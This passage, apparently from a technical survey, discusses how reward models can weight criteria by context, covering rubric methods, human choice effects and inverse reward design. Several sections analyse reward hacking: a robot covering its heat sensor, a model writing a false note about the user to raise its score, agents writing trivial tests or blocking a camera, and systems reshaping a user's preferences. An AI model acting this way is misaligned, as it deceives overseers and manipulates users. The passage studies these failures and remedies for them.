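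An alternative is to give a judge the criteria and let it balance them without stated weights. PaTaRM (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) works this way. It combines general criteria with criteria written for the particular prompt and answer, and produces a single score. Jian and colleagues cite earlier work by Gunjal and colleagues as evidence that such implicit weights can do better than explicit ones. In their own experiments with an 8-billion-parameter base model, PaTaRM scored 78.7 on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to superficial differences in style, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data scored 70.3. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, 86.3 to 84.3. PaTaRM also writes out its reasoning and generates criteria, which the Bradley–Terry model does not, so these results don't isolate the effect of implicit weights. Because PaTaRM's criteria can depend on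 the answer, it may also judge two answers to the same prompt by different standards.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a weighted rubric for each prompt before training starts, along with short programs that check exact requirements such as a word limit. The same rubric and programs apply to every answer to that prompt. A language model also gives each answer an overall score without using the rubric. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall score alone 80.0. Averaging the two gave 84.7, and adding the programs raised this to 85.1.

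The overall judgement beat the explicit weights, but it could also notice qualities that the rubric left out. The larger gain from combining the two suggests that they make different mistakes. Weng and colleagues didn't compare ways of weighting the criteria, and their combination reintroduces a fixed weight. In these tests, the programs account for a third of the reward whenever a prompt has a requirement they can check. If a word limit is the only such requirement, it gets a third of the reward, whether it is a strict rule for a competition or a passing preference.

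Implicit weights are harder to check than explicit ones, a drawback these scores don't measure. Developers can inspect explicit weights and correct one that is wrong for a particular prompt, but they can examine a judge's implicit weights only by testing its choices. Those choices can be unstable. In the RMGAP tests, for example, general language models changed their rankings when the prompt was only reworded.

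Even accurate weights can produce the wrong reward if the verifier misjudges whether an answer meets a criterion. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. If the verifier gives an answer credit for a warning it doesn't contain, putting more weight on the warning increases the reward for leaving it out.

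### Weights that follow the system's failures

Some methods change the weights during training to emphasize whatever the language model is currently doing badly. This can help training, but it doesn't address context-dependent importance, because the weights change even when the user's needs stay the same.

Focal Reward is a clear example. For each prompt, the language model writes eight answers and a judge scores them on every criterion. The method then calculates how fully the answers already satisfy criterion k, counting the better answers more heavily. If P is this level of satisfaction, from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to

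(original weight) × (1 − P)²,

leaving aside a small constant that keeps the factor above zero.

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to the correct dose and a polite tone. Early in training, the answers score 0.5 on dose and 0.9 on tone. The factors are 0.25 and 0.01, so the dose gets 96% of the weight. If the model later masters the dose but becomes curt, the scores swap and tone gets 96%, even though the parent who asked the question still cares about the dose as much as before.

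By moving the weights this way, Focal Reward raised the average benchmark score by 2.2, 1.4 and 2.5 points for the three models, compared with the best fixed-weight method. One likely reason is that a criterion met by every answer can't help training distinguish between them. Moving the weights is risky when criteria conflict, because the temporary weights then determine which criterion the model sacrifices. Focal Reward limits this risk somewhat by multiplying the original weights, so a criterion with an original weight of zero stays at zero, and better original weights for each prompt would still affect the final ones.

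MetaRubric limits the adjustment more strictly. It sorts criteria into four classes: nice to have, should have, must have, and errors to avoid at all costs. Each class has a base weight. After each stage of training, the weight of a group of criteria becomes

(base weight) × exp(τ),

where τ rises if the model fails that group more often than average and falls if it fails it less often. Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The limit on τ then lets a weight at most double or halve. That alone wouldn't preserve the order, because a doubled "should have" would weigh 4 and a halved "must have" only 2. A separate rule therefore keeps more serious criteria above less serious ones of the same kind.

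On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, Fan and Yoon report accuracy gains of 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The gains over the best of the other training algorithms they tried were only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single training run. MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and checks answers for evidence, so the adjusted weights account for only part of the effect.

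Fan and Yoon also took the rubric from the end of MetaRubric training, with its revised wording and weights, and used it unchanged to train the same model again. On the hard part of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model's accuracy score was 8.8 before training and 13.0 after full MetaRubric training. With the final rubric it reached only 9.0, less than the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The final weights seem to have suited the mistakes the model was making late in training. If they had been a more accurate record of what patients need, they should have worked at least as well from the start.

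One component of MetaRubric deals with context directly by pairing each prompt with a copy in which one relevant fact is different, such as a patient's age changing from 40 to 60. Each criterion gets a label that records whether it stays the same across the pair or changes in what it requires, how much it counts or whether it applies. A criterion whose weight changes with the patient's age is a case of context-dependent importance, and the label identifies the fact responsible. However, when Fan and Yoon removed other components one at a time, they kept the paired prompts in every version, so those tests don't show how much the pairs contribute.

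## What can go wrong once context is represented?

A reward model can set the right weight in every context and still lead to bad behaviour. An agent may gain reward by changing the context, and a reward that applies in only one context can change behaviour in the others. Engineers also need enough data for each context, and the model may copy shifts in human judgement that have nothing to do with what people want.

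### When the agent can change the context

Suppose the reward for an action a is

R(a) = w(c(a))·φ(a)

where φ is a feature, w is its weight and c is the context, which may depend on what the agent does. Differentiating gives

dR/da = w(c)·(dφ/da) + φ(a)·(dw/dc)·(dc/da).

The term w(c)·(dφ/da) rewards the agent for improving the feature at its current weight, which is what designers usually intend. The extra term, φ(a)·(dw/dc)·(dc/da), rewards the agent for changing the weight through the context. A fixed-weight reward has no such term, because dw/dc is zero.

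In the stove example, with heat h and clearance d, the extra term is why the robot can increase a reward of 2·h·d by turning the burner on. With the calibrated feature 1 − h(1 − d) and the same weight of 2, the extra term rewards the robot for cooling the stove instead. If nobody is using the burner, turning it off is a good way to protect the gripper.

The reward model receives a sensor reading, which the robot can lower without cooling the stove. Suppose the direct path and the detour keep their earlier clearance and efficiency values, turning the burner off reduces efficiency by 0.3, and covering the heat sensor reduces it by 0.1.

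| Plan | Score from the reward model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path past the hot stove | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Detour past the hot stove | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Turn the burner off, then take the direct path | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Cover the sensor, then take the direct path | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The robot covers the sensor, which is the worst of the four plans. The formula is correct for every temperature, so better weights wouldn't help.

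*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) provides a way to look for such problems before training. The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. In one example, a recommendation system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the number of clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but the system could also get more clicks by making the user's opinions more predictable.

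*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) shows that, in a diagram with one decision, a control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The stove's heat and the sensor reading both meet this condition, so an engineer can't distinguish the legitimate plan from the tampering using the diagram alone. The engineer can also ask whether each plan would still be worth the effort if the score used the stove's actual temperature, which is true of turning the burner off but not of covering the sensor.

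### A fixed prompt and a long task

The same test suggests that a gating network is safer when the gate reads only the user's prompt and the model gives a single answer, because the answer can't affect the prompt. The model may still misjudge who is asking, but it can't raise its reward by changing the weights the gate assigns.

In a long task, the context often includes the model's own notes and earlier answers. In the earlier example of a child asking about paracetamol, the gate gives the careful answer 0.77 and the brief one 0.41. If the model first writes in its notes that the user is a paediatrician, and the gate reads those notes, the brief answer scores 0.81. A model trained on the total reward for the task could therefore learn to write the false note. Restricting the gate to the user's messages helps only partly, because what the user writes next depends on what the model tells them.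 This argument is an inference from the path test, which neither paper applied to gating networks.

In experiments in simple settings, agents have learned to influence how their later actions are rewarded. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The model earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance because they all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. In a small grid world, another agent learned to block a camera and then score twice when it should have scored once. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which independently reproduces the second experiment, calls it "a clean analogue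 of sensor tampering".

Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. An agent that blocks the camera therefore gets no credit for the extra score this makes possible, unless the overseer thinks blocking the camera is a good idea. In the programming task, the model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

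MONA doesn't prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step, such as a robot covering the sensor and crossing the kitchen in one movement. It also fails if the overseer bases approval on the actual outcome, because the approval then rewards the earlier step for the later gain. An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues consider the risks from current systems too limited to justify giving up such strategies, so they recommend studying MONA for much more capable systems instead of using it now.

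### When the context is a person

An agent can also change the user's preferences, which determine how much each feature should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him one anyway, he rates that action −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each additional conspiracy theory +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore convert him.

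Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob but can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but damages their trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Another option is to freeze the context at the start of the task. The reward becomes w(c₀)·φ(a), where c₀ is the initial context, and the extra term disappears. But a robot that checks the temperature only once will ignore a burner that a cook lights later. Similarly, a system with frozen context would keep serving preferences that its user has outgrown. Freezing also doesn't stop a system from influencing its user's preferences. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages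 him to become a poet, and so changes those preferences.

The weights could instead follow the context that would have occurred without the agent. The robot would then respond to the cook's burner and gain nothing by covering the sensor, but it would also get no credit for turning off a burner that someone had left on. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including versions of these, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest objective accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

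The problem is easier for a physical context such as heat, because the stove has a definite temperature that engineers can measure with a second sensor the robot can't reach. There is no equivalent measurement of which of Bob's preferences should count.

### Too little data for each context

Fitting a separate weight for each context removes the error from averaging different contexts, but it leaves fewer judgements for estimating each weight. If the contexts are similar enough, one pooled weight is more accurate.

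Suppose engineers collect n ratings in each of two kitchens, one with a gas stove and one with an electric stove. Each rating gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the weight on clearance, with variance σ². Let δ be the difference between the two true weights. The expected squared errors are

separate weights: σ²/n

one pooled weight: σ²/(2n) + δ²/4.

Pooling halves the noise because it uses twice as many ratings. The cost is a bias of δ/2 in each kitchen, since the pooled weight aims at the midpoint. Pooling therefore wins when

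δ² < 2σ²/n.

In the earlier model of routes past the stove, regret is k/4 times the squared error in the weight, so the same rule minimises average regret whatever the robot's capability.

The table uses invented values. The true weights are 2.2 for gas and 1.8 for electric, so δ = 0.4, and the variance of a single rating is 4. The last column shows a compromise in which both estimates move partway towards their average.

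| Ratings per kitchen | Separate weights | One pooled weight | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.018 |

With fewer than 50 ratings per kitchen, the engineers should ignore the type of stove. For cold and hot stoves, whose weights differ by 2, separate weights are better once there are more than two ratings for each.

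Statisticians call the compromise partial pooling. It keeps a fraction

λ = (δ²/4) / [δ²/4 + σ²/(2n)]

of the estimated difference between the kitchens. This is a sixth with 10 ratings per kitchen, a half with 50 and four fifths with 200. The compromise beats both alternatives in every row, although in practice the engineers don't know δ and have to estimate it, which is easier when they have many contexts to compare.

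The number of contexts doubles with each yes-or-no fact represented. Ten such facts about a kitchen define 1,024 contexts, so 20,000 ratings spread evenly would give about 20 for each. A weight estimated separately for each context would then have a squared error of 0.2. A single weight estimated from all the ratings would be more accurate on average unless the variance of the true weights across contexts exceeded about 0.2.

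That average can hide a context where pooling is dangerous. If the true weight is 2 in one of the 1,024 contexts and 0 in all the others, the variance is only 0.004, so the rule strongly favours pooling. But in the one context where clearance matters, the pooled weight has a squared error of about 4, compared with 0.2 for a separate weight. Engineers who know a context is dangerous should collect extra judgements there and give it its own weight, even if pooling looks better on average.

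### Human choices shift for irrelevant reasons

A reward model that responds to context can also learn changes in judgement that it should ignore, and psychologists have found many of these. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988, reprinted 2012) compares two ways of asking about a trade-off. In a choice task, people pick one of two options. In a matching task, they fill in a missing value, such as a price, that would make the two options equally good. The attribute that people consider more important counts for more when they choose than when they match, so the weights are not stable and the two tasks can imply different rankings. For example, people tended to choose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one, but the costs they filled in tended to imply the opposite preference.

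A robot's designers could run into the same discrepancy. If users consider safety more important than speed, clearance would probably get a higher weight from pairwise comparisons than from asking them how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. The two weights could differ even if the same people answered both kinds of question about the same stove.

Other options affect choices too. Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) distinguishes the background context (options a person has seen before) from the local context (the other options on offer now). In its model, the background changes the weights on the attributes, and the local context adds a component that depends on how each option compares with the others in the set.

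*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reports two experiments in which the options people saw earlier affected their later choices. In a test of background effects, people first chose between computers for which extra memory cost either $4 or $0.50 per kilobyte. Everyone then chose between the same computers, with extra memory at $2 per kilobyte. Of those who had seen the expensive memory, 52% picked the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the cheap memory. In the second experiment, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or discs. When giving up one coupon had added $5 in cash to the earlier gifts, 73% picked the later gift with more cash, compared with 47% when it had added $15.

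To test the local context, the researchers offered a choice between an Emerson microwave oven and a better, more expensive Panasonic, both at 35% off. The Panasonic got 43% of the choices. When they added a larger Panasonic at only 10% off, the first Panasonic's share rose to 60% and the Emerson's fell from 57% to 27%. No model that gives each oven a fixed score can reproduce this. In the Bradley–Terry model extended to three options, a new option takes choices from the other two in proportion to their shares, so the ratio of the first Panasonic's share to the Emerson's would have stayed at about 0.75 instead of rising to 2.2.

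A reward should not necessarily copy all of these effects. It should account for the stove's heat, because the heat changes what happens to the gripper. The computer prices are a less clear case, though Simonson and Tversky point out that a buyer who has seen memory at $4 can reasonably conclude that $2 is a good deal. They find the gift result harder to justify, since the earlier gifts give people no information about how much a book is worth to them. The extra oven also added no information, because everyone had already examined all the ovens.

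A reasonable rule is for the reward model to copy a context effect if the context changes what the options do for the person, or gives them true information about it. This rule doesn't settle whether to copy people's frequent preference for a middle option over two extremes. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a debate about whether that preference is a bias or a sensible inference. Shoppers may be unsure what they want but know roughly how their tastes compare with other people's, so the range of products in a shop can help them choose. The inference would be less sensible for someone comparing three answers sampled from a chatbot, because those answers aren't evidence of what other users want.

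The size of these effects is also uncertain. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* notes that some have failed to replicate, including the attraction effect, in which an inferior third option makes a similar but better one more popular. The microwave result, which had 60 people in each group, is an example of that effect.

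*Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) lists other influences on reported preferences, including task instructions, visual background and how a question frames information. Engineers can randomise these details when collecting judgements and leave them out of the reward model's input, so that the model can't learn to rely on them. They can also have the model score each answer separately, which prevents it from reproducing the microwave pattern. But randomising only averages the effects, and if choosing and matching give clearance different weights, the average isn't necessarily the right weight.

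### A reward confined to one context

A reward can apply in exactly the context its designers intended and still change behaviour in other contexts. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an unusually clear case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

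The investigation led to a setting that let users pick a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

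OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common during training with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. This was a failure of policy generalisation, meaning that the language model carried a habit from the context where it earned reward into others. The reward did overvalue creature words in the Nerdy setting, but it gave no credit for them elsewhere, so the spread was not caused by a reward that ignored context. A gating network that set the weight on playfulness to zero outside that setting would not have prevented the spread.

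A simple model shows how the habit can spread. Suppose the log-odds that an answer mentions a goblin are b + u·z, where z is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. The term b applies to every answer, while u applies only to Nerdy ones. When the model is trained with the prompt, each gradient step changes b and u by the same amount. If the log-odds in Nerdy answers rise by 2, then b rises by 1, and the odds of a goblin in other answers rise by a factor of 2.7. No reward outside the Nerdy setting lowers b again. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of this kind. A real network has billions of parameters, but they too are largely shared between contexts.

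OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as worked examples in later training, and these examples no longer depend on the original reward. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

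The evidence for transfer is strong but indirect, and it comes from OpenAI's own account. The two rates rose together, but the company doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the creatures disappeared.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Developers could catch this kind of spread earlier by measuring a rewarded behaviour in contexts where the reward doesn't apply, and could penalise it there if it rises. They would also need to keep outputs from the rewarded context out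 of general training data, or the habit could return after the reward is gone.

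## What can be done about a context nobody has identified?

Calibrated features, gating networks and paired prompts all depend on someone knowing which circumstances matter. If nobody has thought of the stove's heat, nobody will ask people about it or give the reward model a thermometer reading. Engineers can still look for signs that something is missing and make a system cautious in situations its designers didn't consider.

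### Predicting a spread of scores

A middling score from an ordinary reward model can mean that the option is mediocre in every context, or that it is excellent in some and terrible in others. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, estimates a range of scores instead. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and treats the option's value as a random draw from a normal distribution. The probability that option a beats option b is then

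Φ[(μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values.

People only say which option they prefer, but their choices carry some information about how much an option's value varies. Suppose a weak option has a mean value of 0 and a strong one has a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A third option with a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation beats the weak one 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its standard deviation is 3, it beats the weak one 63% of the time and the strong one 37% of the time. Wider variation therefore makes an option's win rates against weak and strong options more similar.

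To measure how much information is missing from a whole data set, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

r² is the share of the variance in value that the reward model's features can explain. In the kitchen example, suppose the near route is always worth 1, and the far route is worth 2 when the stove is hot and 0 when it is cold. If one stove in ten is hot, the routes have mean values of 1 and 0.2, and the variance between those means is 0.16. The variances within the routes are 0 and 0.36, which average 0.18. The total variance is therefore 0.34, so r² is 0.16/0.34, or 0.47, and the heat of the stove accounts for the other 53%.

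Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this measure on HH-RLHF, whose labels follow two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. The models didn't receive the criterion.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave their lowest value for the combined data, as they should. But one version's value for harmlessness alone was the same as the other's for the combined data, so no fixed threshold shows that context is missing. An engineer needs a model to compare against, such as one of the same kind trained on a part of the data where the judgements follow one criterion.

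The range can also guide the choice of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and bad by another. This made the reward models less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

In a separate test in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), single-score models gave similar rewards whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair. Distributional models effectively identified the responses that divided annotators. A baseline that predicted means and variances and treated the two responses' scores as independent was less accurate than the other models at predicting preferences. A version with a different training objective did better than this baseline at both predicting preferences and identifying divisive responses.

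When context is hidden, it is questionable to assume that the values of two routes being compared are independent, because both routes pass the same stove. If they stay equally far from it, the more efficient route is better at any temperature. A model that draws the two values independently can fit this result only with narrow spreads or widely separated means, so it may understate how much heat changes each route's value.

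### Corrections that no weighting explains

Robots often learn from people who guide the arm through a task or push it when it goes wrong. A robot normally treats a push as evidence about the weights on its features, even if the person was concerned about something those features leave out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds a second unknown, β, called situational confidence, which measures how well the robot's features explain the person's behaviour. β is high if some set of weights makes the behaviour look efficient and low if every set makes it look random, in which case the robot should learn little from that behaviour.

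For pushes, they estimate β by comparing the person's effort with the smallest effort that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, with k = 2 and λ = 1. Someone pushes the arm down with force 3 and sideways with force 1. A downward push of 3 alone would have had the same effect on height, so β = 2/[2(10 − 9)] = 1. Someone else, moving the arm away from a hot stove, pushes it sideways with force 3 and down with force 1. A downward push of 1 alone would have had the same effect on height, so β = 2/[2(10 − 1)] = 0.11. The robot has no feature that explains the sideways push, so it should hardly change its weight on height, whereas an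 ordinary learner would conclude that this person wanted the arm lower.

Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had a feature for avoiding the laptop, and when people demonstrated this, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. It had no feature for keeping the cup away from people's bodies, and confidence was low for every set of weights when they demonstrated that instead.

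Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting themselves also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula required lowering it immediately. The robot had the right feature but couldn't clearly identify it from a single demonstration, although all twelve demonstrations together were enough.

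In a later study, twelve participants corrected the robot while it worked. When they corrected for a feature the robot didn't represent, estimating β significantly reduced the robot's final error and the unwanted changes participants noticed. When the robot did represent the feature, estimating β made no significant difference to the error. Participants didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

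Context-dependent importance is harder to detect this way than a missing feature. If the robot already has clearance as a feature, a higher weight on clearance fully explains a push away from a hot stove. Any single correction fits some set of weights, but no set fits the corrections from both hot and cold stoves. Even then, if nine stoves in ten are cold, the data look like those of someone who prefers the direct path and makes a mistake one time in ten. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can confuse misspecification with slight noise, and say the robot would need much more human input to tell them apart.

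### An audit of one circumstance at a time

Developers can look for unidentified context where they find wide spreads or unexplained corrections. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the options for which hidden context seems to have a large effect. Developers could also ask annotators who disagreed about a pair to explain their choices. This gives them a list of suspected circumstances to test directly.

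The test keeps two responses fixed, changes one fact in the prompt, and compares the change in the model's ranking with the change in people's. For the paracetamol question, the fact could be whether the user is a doctor or a child. Each participant should see only one version of the prompt, because seeing both would suggest that the fact is supposed to matter. If people's ranking reverses and the model's doesn't, the model is missing a context. If only the model's ranking reverses, it is responding to something that people consider irrelevant.

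Importance can change without a reversal, so developers should also record the scores. For the two paths in the kitchen, they would calculate

[R(detour, hot) − R(direct, hot)] − [R(detour, cold) − R(direct, cold)].

With the true reward, the score difference changes by 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The detour has 0.6 more clearance, so the weight on clearance has risen by 1.2/0.6 = 2. With a fixed-weight reward the change is always zero, even if the reward has a separate term for heat. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same calculation works for people, with the log-odds of their choices in place of the score differences.

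About 60% of people choose the direct path when the stove is cold and 31% when it is hot. With about 45 judgements per kitchen, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing that the majority has switched takes more judgements, about 200 in the cold kitchen, where opinion is closer to even, and 50 in the hot one.

### Noise, and contexts that leave no trace

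With all these methods, noise can look like hidden context. Random errors in judgement also widen the predicted spreads, so a low r² can come from careless annotators as well as from an unrecorded context variable such as temperature.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't always help. Suppose the annotators in one group have firm preferences but are evenly divided between two answers. In a second group, nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice, so they pick at random. Both groups produce a 50–50 split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous choices between two options cannot tell such groups apart, however good the estimator is. Developers would have to collect different data, for example by letting people answer "neither" or by asking the same person again in the same context.

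A context that never occurs in the data is a more serious problem. If every stove in training was cold, heat could not have produced disagreement, a wider spread or unexplained corrections, and the r² could be close to 1. An audit would reveal the gap only if someone thought to test a hot stove.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A system can allow for such gaps if it keeps track of what its training could not have shown. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, begin with how people write rewards. A designer has certain environments in mind and chooses a reward that produces good behaviour there. The written reward is therefore evidence about the true reward, but only as far as those environments could distinguish one possible reward from another. In symbols,

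P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

where T is the true reward earned by a robot that follows the written reward in the training environment. Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

Suppose engineers design a robot for kitchens in which every stove is cold, and write the reward R = e, which counts only efficiency. The robot has a thermometer, so it considers true rewards of the form

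R = e + a·d + b·h·d

where a is the value of clearance near any stove and b is its extra value near a hot one. The correct values are a = 0 and b = 2.

Let a be either 0 or 2, with equal probability at first, and suppose the engineers could have written either weight on clearance. The robot takes the direct path if they write 0 and the detour if they write 2. With β = 5, engineers who wanted a = 0 would write 0 about 88% of the time, because the direct path is better by 0.4. Engineers who wanted a = 2 would write 0 2% of the time. Since they wrote 0, the probability that a is 0 rises to 98%.

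The probability of each value of b doesn't change, because h was 0 in every training kitchen and engineers who wanted b = 2 would have written the same reward as those who wanted b = 0. The robot has learned that clearance doesn't matter near a cold stove, but it still treats whether clearance matters near a hot one as unknown. This works only because h·d is among the features it considers. Without a thermometer, it would be 98% confident that a = 0 applies to hot stoves too.

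### Which plan is the cautious one?

The robot now has to act with several candidate rewards. If it maximises the average over the candidates, it behaves as if it had a single average weight, and its uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst-case reward across the candidates.

In the stove example, a simple version of this rule picks the wrong path. The table shows the rewards for passing a hot stove, with a = 0.

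| Path | b = 0 | b = 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The robot takes the direct path, close to the burner, because clearance counts as a gain and the worst case is that it is worth nothing. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a planner that favours actions whose reward varies little between candidate reward functions. That planner could make the same mistake here, since the direct path's reward varies by 0.4 and the detour's by 1.6.

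If the engineers instead penalise closeness, replacing b·h·d with −b·h·(1 − d), the worst cases become −0.7 for the direct path and 0.1 for the detour. The paths still rank in the same order for each value of b, but the cautious choice is now the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary and shouldn't affect the plan, so they compare each reward with a reference point.

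One of their reference points depends on all the rewards available under the same candidate. With two paths, using it is equivalent to comparing Bradley–Terry probabilities. The direct path has a 60% chance of being chosen if b = 0 and 31% if b = 2, while the detour has 40% and 69%. The robot takes the detour because its lowest probability, 40%, is higher than the direct path's 31%. Another reference point, the average features seen in training, performed best in their tests, but it would still favour the direct path here if clearance is treated as a gain.

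The result also depends on which candidate weights the robot considers. If it also considered b = −2 possible, meaning that clearance near a hot stove is bad, the detour's lowest probability would fall to 17% and the robot would take the direct path again. Inverse reward design identifies which weights the training did not determine, but someone still has to supply a sensible range for them.

### Experiments and objections

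Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot travels to a target over dirt and grass. The designer's training map has no lava, so the written reward doesn't penalise it, but 5% of the test map is lava. The robot often crossed the lava when it followed the written reward literally, but mostly avoided it when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning.

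In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings of some squares in the test. The literal robot went to squares that one sensor identified as the target, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. The method also worked when the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The written reward then depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the measurements. This made it harder to infer which weights on the measurements the training had not determined.

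The robot in Lavaland could usually reach its target through familiar terrain, but in the kitchen both paths past a hot stove are unfamiliar. The robot therefore can't avoid the unknown unless it can wait or ask.

Even in the grid world, the robot is too cautious, because it also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The method is still more selective than early stopping, which also limits optimisation in familiar situations.

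The method also requires a lot of computation. Estimating how likely a designer was to write one reward requires calculating how the robot would have behaved under the alternatives, which means solving a planning problem for each. The 2024 survey *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* concludes that these computational demands and the simplified assumptions about rewards and environments limit the method in complex settings. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, requiring only a prior over possible rewards and a practical way to update it.

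### When a feature comes apart

Inverse reward design treats the weights as uncertain but assumes that the features keep their meaning. Sometimes a feature that was clear in training becomes ambiguous in a new setting, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.

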